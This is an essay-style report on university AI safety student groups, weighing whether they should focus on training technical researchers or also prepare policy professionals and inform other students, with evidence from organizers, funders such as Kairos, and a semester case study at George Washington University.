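# What University AI Safety Groups Are For: Training Researchers or Informing Graduates

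## What are university AI safety groups, and what are they meant to achieve?

University AI safety groups are student-run organizations that teach about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and help their members work on reducing those risks. AI safety includes scientific work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and work on the laws and institutions that govern the companies building them. People in the field worry most about catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping somebody build a weapon. Nearly a hundred groups exist, and most are less than five years old. Many grew out of clubs for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

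Organizers agree on the broad purpose but disagree about which students matter most to it. Some would focus on future technical researchers, who do scientific or engineering research on making AI systems safe. Others also want to prepare policy professionals, who work on AI rules or institutions in government, think tanks or advocacy bodies, and to give students headed for other careers a sound grasp of the arguments. Most of the public evidence comes from organizers, writing on two online forums (the EA Forum and LessWrong), and from their funders. Both know the work at first hand but have reasons to think well of it.

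### A semester in a group

The semester starts with recruitment. Organizers email department lists, set up a table at the club fair, ask professors for two minutes at the start of a lecture, and give away pizza and books. All this is meant to fill the intro fellowship, which despite its name is usually just a course: six to eight weekly sessions in which a facilitator and a handful of students discuss readings. Many groups adapt AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that the researcher Richard Ngo first put together in 2021. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

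Programs vary by campus. At Columbia University, CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* lasts eight weeks, with dinner provided and no homework, and students may also take the club's policy fellowship at the same time. Durham AI Safety's *Our Programs* lists reading groups open to people from any background. These groups have covered papers on AI law and policy as well as technical research.

Students who want more can go on to paper discussions, retreats or an upskilling program, which trains them in machine learning engineering. These programs usually use material from ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a London bootcamp that publishes its coding exercises online, so a student club can work through them on its own.

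After that, groups mostly send people elsewhere. One common next step is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, run by the nonprofit Kairos, in which early-career people spend three months on a research project with an experienced mentor (Kairos, 2024). SPAR is part-time and remote, so students can fit it around classes, and its projects include policy and strategy research as well as technical work. In autumn 2025 it had 309 participants on 80 projects. MATS (originally ML Alignment Theory Scholars) is full-time and harder to get into. Its participants work for some months under an established researcher, mostly in Berkeley or London. Few campuses have enough experienced researchers to reproduce either program, but a group can find students and help them become credible applicants.

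### From first contact to lower risk

A theory of change describes the steps by which a group's activities are supposed to reduce risks from AI. Suppose three students attend the same information session in September and all finish the intro course.

A computer science student in one of these groups might spend the spring on ARENA exercises, get into SPAR and then MATS, and take a research job at an AI company or a nonprofit. Her research will reduce risk only if it produces something useful, such as a better test for deceptive behavior in AI models, and developers adopt it. A public policy student might instead write a paper on AI regulation with a mentor and find a job in a legislator's office. For that work to reduce risk, better advice has to lead to better rules, and somebody has to enforce them.

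The history student enjoys the course and goes to work for a newspaper. He is what organizers might call an informed graduate, a former participant who understands the main arguments about AI risk but works outside the field. Organizers hope he will judge claims about AI better than he otherwise would, as an editor and as a voter, and perhaps point a friend toward the field or move into it himself later. They can count the computer scientist and the policy student because each ends up in a placement, meaning a paid fellowship or job in AI safety or AI policy, but probably nobody will record what the history student did with what he learned.

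These chains are long and can fail early. Organizers at the University of British Columbia report in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that people often need months or years of exposure before they fully absorb the arguments about AI risk. Some of their students also face financial pressure or family expectations that rule out such an uncertain career. For these students, becoming an informed graduate may be the realistic outcome, whatever the organizers intended.

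Few organizers defend only one of the three aims, and they don't have to, since the same intro course can serve all three students. They argue about how to spend the next hour of an organizer's time, and they were already making that choice in the plans they wrote in 2022.

### The plans of 2022

In mid-2022, only about 16 university groups were running substantial AI safety activities, compared with more than 80 EA groups. Only a handful offered anything on AI governance. At Georgia Tech, 33 students had taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course that spring, about 30 of them new to the university's EA group. By the organizers' count, about 15 finished it planning to work in AI safety, though some will have dropped those plans since. Michael Chen, one of the organizers, thought other universities could do the same, because most students had never heard of the subject. He thought the field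 needed people in policy, software engineering, security, operations, social science and communications as well as researchers.

Mukobi (2022), in *The Tree of Life*, drew on Chen's ideas to plan a new group at Stanford. It would begin with mass outreach, inviting students from across the university to an opening session with free food and books. Those who signed up would join a reading group, which would also test their fit. Students who finished it, wanted to continue and seemed promising to the organizers would become core members, with regular one-to-one meetings, weekly coworking sessions and substantial help finding a job. Professionals and former members would then mentor them and pass on openings.

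Mukobi calculated that an organizer with ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight students each, hold five half-hour meetings and run one event. Four such organizers could therefore teach 64 students in reading groups but meet with only 20 core members.

The reading groups would use the technical curriculum by default, with a governance version for students better suited to it, such as those studying public policy. The plan had much less room for the history student. Mukobi expected many people to discover during the reading group that they didn't want to work in AI safety, and regarded them as the "false positives" that any broad outreach will catch. On this view, nothing had gone wrong, but little had been gained. An organizer who values informed graduates would consider informing these same people one of the group's main results.

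Mukobi's proposed measure of success supports the same conclusion. It was the number of students the group *counterfactually* steered into useful careers, meaning those who would not have entered the field without it. Mukobi wanted to balance this count against how skilled those people became, the group's sense of community, and its reputation on campus. It is hard to judge how well the whole design worked because the Stanford group didn't fully follow it. In a note added in June 2023, Mukobi called the group's first academic year quite successful but said it had diverged significantly from some of the plans.

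*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how a group of about 15 students who read papers together grew into two large organizations, one at each university, over three months in autumn 2022. Their introductory fellowship drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130, in 13 weekly reading groups. The organizers advertised to advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and they emphasized the interesting technical problems in AI safety more than its ethical importance.

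About 60 of the 130 were still attending when the organizers wrote, and dropout was much higher at MIT, where the program had started later and had no office. Two much smaller fellowships on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants. I would not read much into that, because the sample is small and people who seek out a niche course may be keener to begin with.

The organizers had meant to spend more of the autumn on machine learning training and research, but more good applicants turned up than they expected, and the intro course for beginners took most of their effort. They later listed this as one of their mistakes, because experienced members had too little to do. The group also took more of its organizers' time than a typical student club does, with over a dozen of them each working more than ten hours a week and several working nearly full-time.

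In the discussion below the same update, a student who had just helped start a group at the University of Southern California asked whether a governance track was worth the trouble. The student didn't want the whole field to be technical. But everyone in the new group was stronger in technical subjects than in philosophy, politics or economics, and recruiting other kinds of students would take effort that could go to existing members. Most disagreements between organizers are similar. Both sides want the field to have people trained in policy, but they disagree about whether a particular club should train them, given its members and time.

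### Growth, and who pays for it

There were about 30 university AI safety groups by November 2022 and about 70 by 2024, though Kairos put its own network at around 50 in a job advertisement. By autumn 2025, Kairos was reporting nearly 100. The counts depend on how one defines a group.

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that Kairos funds to find founders for new groups, reported in July 2026 that only 37 of the top 100 US universities had an AI safety group. Its list of priority universities includes the University of Southern California, where students had started a group in 2022, which suggests that groups can lapse once their founders graduate. The initiative's organizers cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which involvement in a university group was the most common career influence. That is a good reason to take groups seriously, but the survey covered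 only people already in the field, so it doesn't measure how many students passed through a group and went into other work.

Support for organizers first came from the EA movement. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023), written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, proposed giving AI safety groups their own support program. Covarrubias argued that the groups needed technical training and a different way of talking to the public, and that a separate identity would help them reach students outside EA. The resulting Fieldbuilder Support Program, which paired organizers with experienced mentors, moved to Kairos in 2024.

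The money still came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its funding program for university groups and handed most AI safety groups over to Kairos, because it thought organizers benefit from more active support than it had been able to give. It had not changed its opinion of the groups' value. Kairos then combined funding and mentoring in a single program, the Pathfinder Fellowship, which gives each group $500 to start and more money based on a budget.

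A year later, Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, and said that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. Most of the grant is for work other than student clubs. Kairos' *Head of Groups* (2026), a job advertisement from September, gives the funding for university groups as $9.5 million over two years, which is still much more than the roughly $1.4 million that Kairos had distributed by autumn 2025.

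Kairos now provides most of the support these groups receive. Its Pathfinder Fellowship accepts organizers of groups that work on technical safety, policy, AI security or the welfare of AI systems. Applicants must help lead a group or plan to found one, and must know enough to explain the core concerns about AI risk to a beginner. Experienced organizers who want only money fill in Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant* with specific goals for the semester and a budget. They can request funding for speakers, an intro fellowship or computing power for technical projects. Neither the fellowship nor the grant sets a quota of researchers or policy people.

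Kairos asks prospective mentors to record a short video on what the main priorities of an AI safety or AI policy group should be, and why (*Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder*, 2025). Applicants can also say whether they would rather advise technical or policy groups.

Still, Kairos favors career preparation. According to its *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026), the fellowship exists to help organizers prepare "themselves and their group members for careers in the field." That description covers future researchers, policy professionals and generalists, who run programs or organizations and do no research (Kairos now considers generalists the scarcer kind of recruit), but not the history student at the newspaper. The published criteria don't stop a group from making informed graduates its main goal, but its organizers would be asking for money from people who put careers first. The criteria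 may also change soon, since the head of groups whom Kairos set out to hire in September 2026 will decide which groups and organizers to back.

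## Should a group mainly train technical researchers?

Organizers who want to concentrate on technical researchers usually argue that few students have the ability to do good research on AI safety, and that a handful of those may account for most of the value. An organizer has perhaps ten hours a week, so an evening spent with thirty students who will never do research leaves less time for the two or three who might. These organizers conclude that a group should find those few students early and give them most of its time.

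The argument depends mostly on the claim about the handful, which is an assumption. Kairos openly assumes that returns to talent are heavy-tailed, meaning that the best few people contribute far more than their share, and concentrates on the participants it finds most promising. Contributions are more even in some other kinds of work. *How much does performance differ between people* cites a meta-analysis in which the top 1% of cooks and mail carriers account for only 3 to 3.7% of total output. Research may well be more lopsided, but nobody has measured by how much for AI safety.

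An example with invented numbers shows what follows if the assumption is right. Suppose 20 students finish an intro course, one of them will produce ten times as much useful research as each of the others, and coaching raises anyone's output by half. An organizer with time to coach five students adds almost twice as much useful research, on average, by coaching that student and four others as by coaching five chosen at random.

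But the organizer has to recognize which student will become an outstanding researcher. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, points out that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later performance. A club judging first-years after six discussion sessions has much less to go on than an employer.

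Still, attention from organizers can matter a lot to the person who gets it. Gabriel Wu, who now does safety research at OpenAI, recalled that students in the Harvard group had singled him out and kept reminding him to apply for things, and he thought this had made a real difference. His account appears in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), which argues from a funder's perspective for recruiting and training people. Bergal acknowledges handpicking the testimonials, and they don't include students whom organizers singled out but who went into other fields, such as banking.

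This argument also applies outside technical research. A few legislative aides, for example, may account for most of the good that student groups do in policy. The argument therefore supports being selective, but a group would need a further reason to focus on researchers.

### Learning from a machine learning club

One such reason is that technical students are easier to attract and test. In 2022, a former head of marketing for Columbia's EA group looked back at a group poster that had invited students to scan a code and talk about AI. Students applied, but not the talented machine learning students. The former marketing head concluded that ambitious people want to build careers and have little interest in sitting around discussing philosophy.

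The organizer's model was ML @ Berkeley, a club of about 50 students who each spend 15 hours a week on machine learning courses and projects. Nobody is paid, including the people who run it, and only about 7% of applicants get in. Members work with other ambitious people on projects that often lead to published papers. The organizer wanted AI safety groups to try a similar approach, using demanding technical work to find out who is driven. Many students could try research, and the group would then invest in those who did well.

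This is a good answer to the selection problem, because organizers no longer have to guess who will be good at research. It also had some support from early evidence from a new group at the University of Southern California (USC), which had built its course around technical projects and attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in its first semester.

However, a machine learning club's popularity shows only that students want to learn machine learning. An Oxford organizer replied that their group put research projects after the intro course because demand was so high that, without the course as a filter, the projects might fill up with students who mainly wanted to make AI more powerful. The proposer suggested starting with a technical training program instead, during which organizers could see who cared about the risks. That might work, but running the program would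 take organizers' time, which was already scarce.

### Should organizers become recruiters?

Another 2022 post took the argument from scarcity much further. Many EA organizers were then thinking of turning their groups toward AI safety. The author thought this was a mistake, because it is hard to sustain a community around a cause in which, by the author's estimate, fewer than 1% of members will find jobs. Recent hiring rounds for technical researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, had drawn about 100 applicants per position, most of them underqualified. The author wanted organizers to build a pipeline aimed at those specific jobs, and to consider leaving their groups to do it. The author argued that clubs spend many hours on things that don't make anyone more employable, and that a central online course and some workshops shared between universities could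 provide most of what is useful about them.

An organizer from Georgia Tech didn't think the hiring figures showed much, because the job advertisements had listed hardly any firm requirements and so attracted people who didn't qualify. General AI clubs do fine even though good AI jobs are hard to get. The organizer also thought students engage more with something local and in person.

Since then, the field has built much of the pipeline the author wanted, in programs such as SPAR and MATS. A campus group no longer has to take a student all the way to a job, which weakens the case both for abandoning clubs and for turning them into research labs. The 1% estimate is an objection to clubs only if the other 99% get nothing worthwhile, which people who value informed graduates deny.

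### An engineers' club and the governance question

The USC student who asked the Harvard organizers about a governance track in 2022 had a more practical reason for a technical focus. The group's members were already technical, and finding other kinds of students would take time away from them.

The student also asked about research. Unlike Harvard, USC had no PhD students to lead projects. A Harvard organizer replied that, without experienced mentors, USC should teach machine learning and leave research for later. The organizer said that students don't learn much from projects they invent themselves, and that a badly supervised project can put them off the field. For a typical technically skilled member who had finished the intro course, the organizer ranked research first, then more machine learning training, reading groups and outreach.

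The organizer didn't answer the governance question. I wouldn't read this as a no, since the organizer had offered to answer only some of a long list of questions, and Harvard was running its own governance courses at the time.

The student's reasoning fills a gap in the argument from rare talent, because a club of engineers can teach engineering well and would probably teach policy badly. But a group's strengths depend partly on where it recruits. If organizers advertise only in computer science lectures, they will find every year that their members are better at computer science, and putting off the governance track will seem sensible each time.

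### If there isn't much time

Training a researcher takes time, and AI systems may soon do safety research better than people can. Once they do, a newly trained researcher will have little to add. A group that expects this soon should favor students who can contribute before it happens.

An organizer applied this reasoning in early 2025, after a workshop in Berkeley, writing that groups should favor graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two to three years. The organizer added that technical students who couldn't contribute to safety research in that time should consider governance, which has less existing work to master. On this view, urgency is a reason for many undergraduates to consider governance instead of technical training.

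A commenter thought the post overrated graduate students. The commenter argued that people with little experience in AI safety had often done some of the best work, and that undergraduates would often look like the better choice over a two-year window. Neither the post nor the comment included any numbers.

Later that year, Georgia Tech's organizers announced that they would spend less time training new undergraduates, who would soon pick up the same skills elsewhere. They wanted to assemble strong teams for real problems, partly, they said, because of timelines. An organizer at the University of Chicago disagreed, saying that giving very junior students their first research experience was one of the most valuable things the Chicago group did. It could bring them to an AI safety job about a year sooner, though getting there would still take three years or more. The organizer argued that it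 makes sense for student groups to plan for slow AI development because they can achieve more in that case, and that the students most worried about short timelines tend to drop out anyway, as three had at Chicago. The organizer admitted to a bias, having always thought short timelines less likely than most other organizers did.

Georgia Tech's organizers replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who came to them for research had no previous exposure to it. They thought a first *published* piece of AI safety work would help these undergraduates more.

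Forecasts have since become much more urgent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before. They published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, but doubted that any would change the overall picture.

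If they are right, a student who joined a reading group this autumn has about a year. Chicago's three-year path and the two-to-three-year window in the 2025 advice are both far too long. But the same forecast leaves a 35–65% chance that AI will not have overtaken the experts by 2028. Most of the value of training a beginner now comes from that possibility, so the Chicago organizer's argument is still somewhat persuasive.

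Kairos is more optimistic because it thinks students now become useful much faster. It used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years to have an impact. In 2026 it cut that estimate to about five to nine months and decided to put more into university groups.

This estimate covers a select set of people, whom Kairos loosely describes as perhaps the top 10% of participants in SPAR and the top 30% in its Pathfinder Fellowship. Pathfinder participants are already group organizers, so even those at the bottom of that 30% are far from typical newcomers. Kairos hasn't published how many people it looked at or what counts as impact. If it noticed some of them because they were moving fast, the estimate is partly circular.

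Kairos thinks the main cause is a stronger sense of urgency. More people are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. This shows that some students are willing to start sooner, but it doesn't show that clubs have found a way to train them faster. I believe the estimate for a few exceptional people, but I wouldn't plan an intro course around it.

Readers of Bergal's post had a similar argument. One guessed that about half of the people taking up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research, and said they would already put less effort into the early stages of recruitment. Another had seen newcomers, including some university students, do useful work in under a year. Another reply conceded that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. Short timelines therefore favor students who are nearly ready to contribute,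 and give a group little reason to insist that they be technical.

### Who will supervise them?

Good junior researchers trained by a university group still need somebody to take them on. John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, found that senior researchers were the bottleneck. Each can supervise only a few juniors, so organizations hire people who need very little supervision. The interviewees also expected organizations to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it.

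Meanwhile, the supply of junior researchers keeps growing. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, even though many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, also lists research managers among the hardest people to find, partly because people who care about AI safety would usually rather do research than manage it.

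Groups have found ways to do more with the mentors they have. At Chicago, experienced organizers manage student projects and outside researchers give only a little time. Georgia Tech has tried a similar arrangement with its own faculty. The Harvard organizer who advised USC thought an hour a week from a mentor would be plenty. These arrangements help students at university, but they don't add senior staff to the organizations where the students will later apply.

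If the field can absorb only a few juniors because mentors are scarce, a group could train just a few students, until they hardly need supervising. This option has some support, since Teichman found strong current demand for people who can quickly run experiments on somebody else's research agenda. But a club with forty members would then be working mainly for three or four of them. And if junior researchers are queuing for supervision, adding one more is worth less than the argument from rare talent implies.

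### Students who end up making AI more capable

Students who can't find a safety job may go into capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. Machine learning skills are just as useful there, and the jobs are easier to find and often better paid. In an online discussion, one person recalled people from earlier AI safety recruitment efforts who couldn't or wouldn't find safety jobs and ended up working on capabilities. None of them came from the newer university groups, but members of those groups were still too young for anyone to know whether they would do the same. Another person knew recent graduates who were applying for both kinds of job.

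A reader commenting on Kairos' 2026 announcement asked how Kairos would stop the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. The reader argued that even good safety work can speed companies up, and that more safety research could make matters worse if the real bottleneck is political.

A university group organizer who doesn't work for Kairos defended it, saying that it screens for people who care about the risks and also supports policy work. The organizer argued that because far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, accidentally training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worth it, and thought the real ratio was much better.

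The reader was not convinced. If the current speed of AI progress takes nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, the reader asked, would training one of each speed progress up or slow it down? The reader wanted a serious effort to get people to leave jobs where they were making things worse.

They were partly arguing about different things, as some arithmetic from the discussion of Bergal's post helps show. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each side improves the ratio from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. That is progress if safety work needs to keep up with capabilities work. But it also means 500 more people are making AI more powerful, which is a setback if the main goal is to gain time.

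MATS had faced the same complaint three years earlier. In its 2023 reply, it estimated that adding one typical participant to safety research matters as much as adding five to ten typical researchers to capabilities work, because it thought much capabilities work was pointless and safety had more easy problems left. MATS also advertised mainly in AI safety circles and paid much less than an industry internship, to discourage people who only wanted a career in AI. Most participants were already graduate students in technical subjects and would probably have gone into machine learning anyway.

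More recently, someone from MATS commented that the break-even point was nearer to 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, though they said 10 was also reasonable. The estimates differ by a factor of ten, so I wouldn't rely on any of them. A more useful figure from the same comment is that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. On that record, the one-for-one case is much too pessimistic about MATS.

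It is less clear that student groups do as well. Only 10% of MATS participants in 2023 were undergraduates, while a club may be teaching machine learning to first-years who haven't chosen a career. On the other hand, a computer science student in 2026 can easily learn that AI companies are hiring without joining a club.

The Harvard organizer advised USC to put the safety material at the start of the course, so that students who only wanted to learn about AI would leave before the technical sessions. A group that does this may lose some of its best programmers, including the ambitious machine learning students the Columbia poster failed to attract.

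## Should a group also train policy professionals and inform other students?

Organizers who want a broader group often say that AI safety needs managers, policy staff and communicators as well as researchers. If so, a group should help some of its members into those jobs. But this argument doesn't justify teaching a history student who is going to work for a newspaper, which makes sense only if students are worth informing even when they never join the field. There is much more evidence that the field needs people in those jobs than that informing other students is worthwhile.

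### A training system built for researchers

In 2025, a newcomer to AI safety who had finished a selective pre-university fellowship spent six months applying for further programs without success. They then spent about 30 hours studying how the field trains people, and counted over 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and each accepted at most 2% of applicants. Yet 25 leaders in effective altruism had ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit for.

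The newcomer thought this system wasted talent. Candidates prove their commitment through fellowships, so many people who now run organizations or advise politicians first had to get in as researchers. Someone who just misses the bar for research might be outstanding at government work, but may never get far enough to show it. The newcomer imagined two applicants for a senior management job. One did MATS, became a researcher and was promoted to manage other researchers. The other has an MBA and managed people at a technology company before discovering AI safety. The newcomer thought employers would see the researcher as more committed, even though MATS is a normal step in a research career.

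An experienced hiring manager replied that they would choose the researcher, though for a different reason. They had taught technical people to manage others adequately, but they could not teach the MBA enough of the technical subject to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, recalling that all the non-technical people they had taught mathematics at an EA organization dropped out.

This is only two people's experience, but it makes sense for anyone who will lead a technical team. It is much less persuasive for a job in a legislator's office, where nobody has to choose between experiments. It also doesn't help a club decide what to do with members who aren't interested in programming.

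### Are generalists the largest gap?

In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers*, Topaz, agucova and Bates (2026) set out Kairos' case that the field is shortest of generalists, such as program managers, chiefs of staff and founders. Organizations told them that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications, but no more than five from people who meet the core requirements. They compared the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows expected in 2026 with about 300 people in programs for non-research roles.

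The contrast between those two totals is less striking given who is in them. The research figure is a projection, based partly on data that ends in late 2024, and it includes fellowships in policy research and part-time programs such as SPAR. A single round of SPAR took in about as many people as all the non-research programs expected in a year. The 300 others include people who are not generalists, such as trainee journalists, people headed for policy jobs in Washington and Brussels, and the student organizers in Pathfinder, most of whom still intend to become researchers.

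Topaz and colleagues also estimate that a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety, compared with a few thousand researchers. The fellowships are therefore training people for the two kinds of work in roughly the same proportions as the field already employs them. Only the hiring evidence can show whether the field needs a different mix, and Topaz and colleagues draw that evidence from their own experience, about 30 conversations with senior leaders, and organizations they don't name. Kairos sees a lot of hiring, but it also had a program to promote, a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists announced in the same post.

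*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats the figure for research fellows, so it is not an independent check. It agrees that organizations struggle to fill jobs in operations and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), but describes much of the evidence as anecdotal. It found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders.

The field may also be short of people whom a student club can't supply. *AI Safety Is Maturing. Is Its Generalist Talent Pipeline?* (2026) draws on seven interviews and one written response, mostly from organizations working on governance or fieldbuilding. Several participants wanted senior professionals with years of experience outside AI safety, while there seemed to be plenty of motivated juniors, a pattern MATS had also found among researchers. One leader who took part said their organization had solved its problem by hiring someone through a referral.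 The interviewers were trying to move into generalist jobs and acknowledged that this inclined them to see a gap, which makes their evidence against a general shortage more credible.

A student group always has a retreat to organize, a budget to keep and facilitators to manage. A member who does these jobs well has something to show an employer, whereas a course on operations won't make a 20-year-old a head of operations. The generalist gap is therefore a good reason to give this work to capable members who don't want to do research, but a weak reason to add another course.

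Policy students need something more specific. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance work, with several hundred participants a year by its author's best guess. Almost nothing is public about what policy employers want, but unpublished data suggests that they are short of experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Many jobs require a particular citizenship or residence in Washington or Brussels, and employers often expect an internship in government. A group can help with some of this. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative, for example, helped organize a policy trip to Washington for promising members. A group can also teach policy students enough about AI to be useful in an office where nobody else understands it.

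### What an informed graduate might do

None of this applies to the history student. He might matter as a voter, official, manager or founder, or he might join the field later. In each case he has to remember what he learned, face a decision where it is relevant, and decide differently because of it.

Few organizers explicitly defend the aim of informing other students, and those who include it usually also promote careers in the field. The University of British Columbia group aimed to have at least four people working on AI safety because of the group within two years, and at least 15 taking the idea more seriously. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, wants more "researchers, policymakers, and bridge-builders," but its programs direct members toward careers in technical work and policy.

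A commenter on Bergal's post went further, saying that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand AI and what is at stake. The comment was not about students in particular, but if it is right, a good discussion with the history student is a central part of the work. Mukobi expressed the opposite opinion in writing of "false positives", as did an organizer who advised in 2025 that groups prefer small gatherings of capable people to large events.

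There is some evidence that a little teaching changes what people think. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study with 100 participants in which short explainers raised both concern about AI risk and support for regulation. But this is a short-term effect in a small sample, and a student who is more worried after a session may no longer be by the next election.

Which harms people learn about also matters. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized trial from March 2026, in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction moved them least, scoring 14 out of 100. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and damage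 to human relationships. An intro course that spends six weeks on catastrophe may therefore inform students well without doing much to make them act.

Adding informed voters is a poor reason to run a group, because a hundred groups that each informed 50 students a year would add only 5,000 such voters annually, spread across several countries. For that to matter, the graduates would have to persuade other people or hold jobs in which one person's judgment counts. A hospital manager who knows that an AI system can pass its tests and still fail in use might insist on a trial period. A founder might decide against building a product that is easy to misuse. These are reasonable hopes, but nobody seems to have studied what former participants do in such jobs.

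The evidence is better for people who join the field later. In the 2023 survey that Bergal reports, 82 of 329 respondents named a university group, without prompting, among the four biggest influences on their careers. The survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, and Bergal warns that the sample was not representative. The published percentages also do not separate people who went straight into the field from those who left and came back.

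One of Bergal's handpicked testimonials is about Rachel Weinberg, who started an effective altruism group at her university and took a semester off to study AI safety. She decided she didn't want to do research, worked as a web developer, and later founded The Curve, a conference that brings together people who disagree about AI. An organizer counting future researchers at the end of that semester would have counted her as a loss. However, she had been far more involved than a typical participant. If timelines are short, people who leave will also have less time to come back.

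### A semester at George Washington University

In January 2026, a student in their last semester at George Washington University (GW), three blocks from the White House, started a group that tried to serve both future policy professionals and other students. GW sends many graduates into government. The founder thought GW students were curious about AI policy but knew little about it, and that the government badly needed people in both parties who understood it.

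The AI Policy Accelerator began as part of an existing student club for foreign policy careers, which supplied a mailing list, official status and some money. Kairos provided most of the funding. The group did not ask members to believe in existential risk, short timelines or even the possibility of AGI. It was meant to be nonpartisan, so if it hosted a Democratic speaker, it should host a Republican one soon after.

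Its open track required little commitment. It offered workshops with pizza, career talks by two organizations that place technical people in government, and a lecture by a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Members also spent three hours at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that hosts the government's AI testing center, and talked to one of the main writers of its guidance on AI risk.

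The writing fellowship was much more demanding. Fellows committed to eight weekly 90-minute workshops, and each was to produce a policy memo good enough for a think tank. Five of the twelve who signed up finished. Many skipped workshops or came without doing the reading, and most started writing late. The founder was not sure the fellowship had been worth anyone's time and would replace it with a reading group.

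The founder had written down four targets at the start of the semester:

| Target | Result | Founder's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 active members | About 50 came to something, about a dozen came regularly | Partial success |
| At least 4 major events | 5 | Success |
| At least 4 members in technology policy or think tank roles | 3, with 3 more waiting to hear | Probable success |
| At least 5 members with published research papers | 5 | Success |

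To the founder's credit, these targets predate the results, but some of the verdicts are generous. A result of three misses a target of four, regardless of what the other applicants heard later. The five papers appear to be the five memos from the writing fellowship, which the group published in its own newsletter, so no outside editor had to accept them.

In an exit survey, members rated the group an average of 8.3 out of 10 for teaching them about AI policy, 7.1 for helping their careers and 8.7 overall. The founder cautioned that students who disliked the group had already left without saying why. The seven writing fellows who dropped out might have given different scores.

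The founder was fairly confident that at least three members were now heading for careers in AI safety or policy who otherwise would not have been. This is one person's judgment of people they knew well, without a comparison group, and the founder conceded that some members would have done well anyway. The founder worked about 15 hours a week and some five other organizers worked about five hours each. Over 13 weeks, even if the founder's estimate is right, that is roughly 170 hours of student time for each changed career, although a second semester should need less. That time is easier to justify if informing the other members was also valuable.

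The founder also doubted whether even successful placements would help in time. A government career can take a decade or more to build, and the founder suspected that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was only two or three years away. But the founder argued that timelines might be longer and that a few people in the right jobs can matter a great deal, citing about a dozen AI safety activists who opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal, but many state officials had opposed it too, so it is hard to tell what the activists contributed. They were also more experienced than recent graduates in their first government jobs.

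### What counts as informed?

By the end of the semester, the founder thought many members had missed the larger question of whether AI might soon exceed human abilities and cause a catastrophe. Most of the memos were about subjects such as deepfakes, mental health chatbots and using AI to boost economic growth. One was about software that sets rents in San Francisco. The founder didn't object to these subjects but thought they were secondary.

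The founder also did not think most members could explain basic technical terms such as token (a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes), GPU (the kind of chip that trains such models) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers). The founder warned that people who work in AI policy notice such gaps and stop taking the speaker seriously.

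Both failures followed from choices that had made the group welcoming. Members could hold any opinion about AI, so nobody had to work through the arguments about existential risk. The founder also wanted students without a technical background to feel at home, so the workshops left out most of the technology. The founder, who knew policy better than engineering, would now give the large risks much more time but was unsure how to teach the technical side, and suggested joint events with computer scientists. A group with both policy and technical students could do this more easily. The engineers at the University of Southern California had the opposite problem, so a joint event might have helped both groups.

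By writing the memos, students practiced explaining issues like deepfakes clearly, which legislators' offices do routinely. The public also cares more about such issues than about extinction. That may be a decent start for a future policy professional, but it is harder to say that the memos informed people about the risks that led the founder to start the group.

The survey score of 8.3 doesn't settle whether students are well informed, because a student who began with no knowledge can learn a lot and still be unable to say how a language model works. The founder's standard is better because it requires members to understand the arguments about superintelligence and existential risk, whether or not they agree with them. A target such as the British Columbia group's, that people should take the idea more seriously, doesn't measure understanding, since a frightening talk can achieve it in an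 hour.

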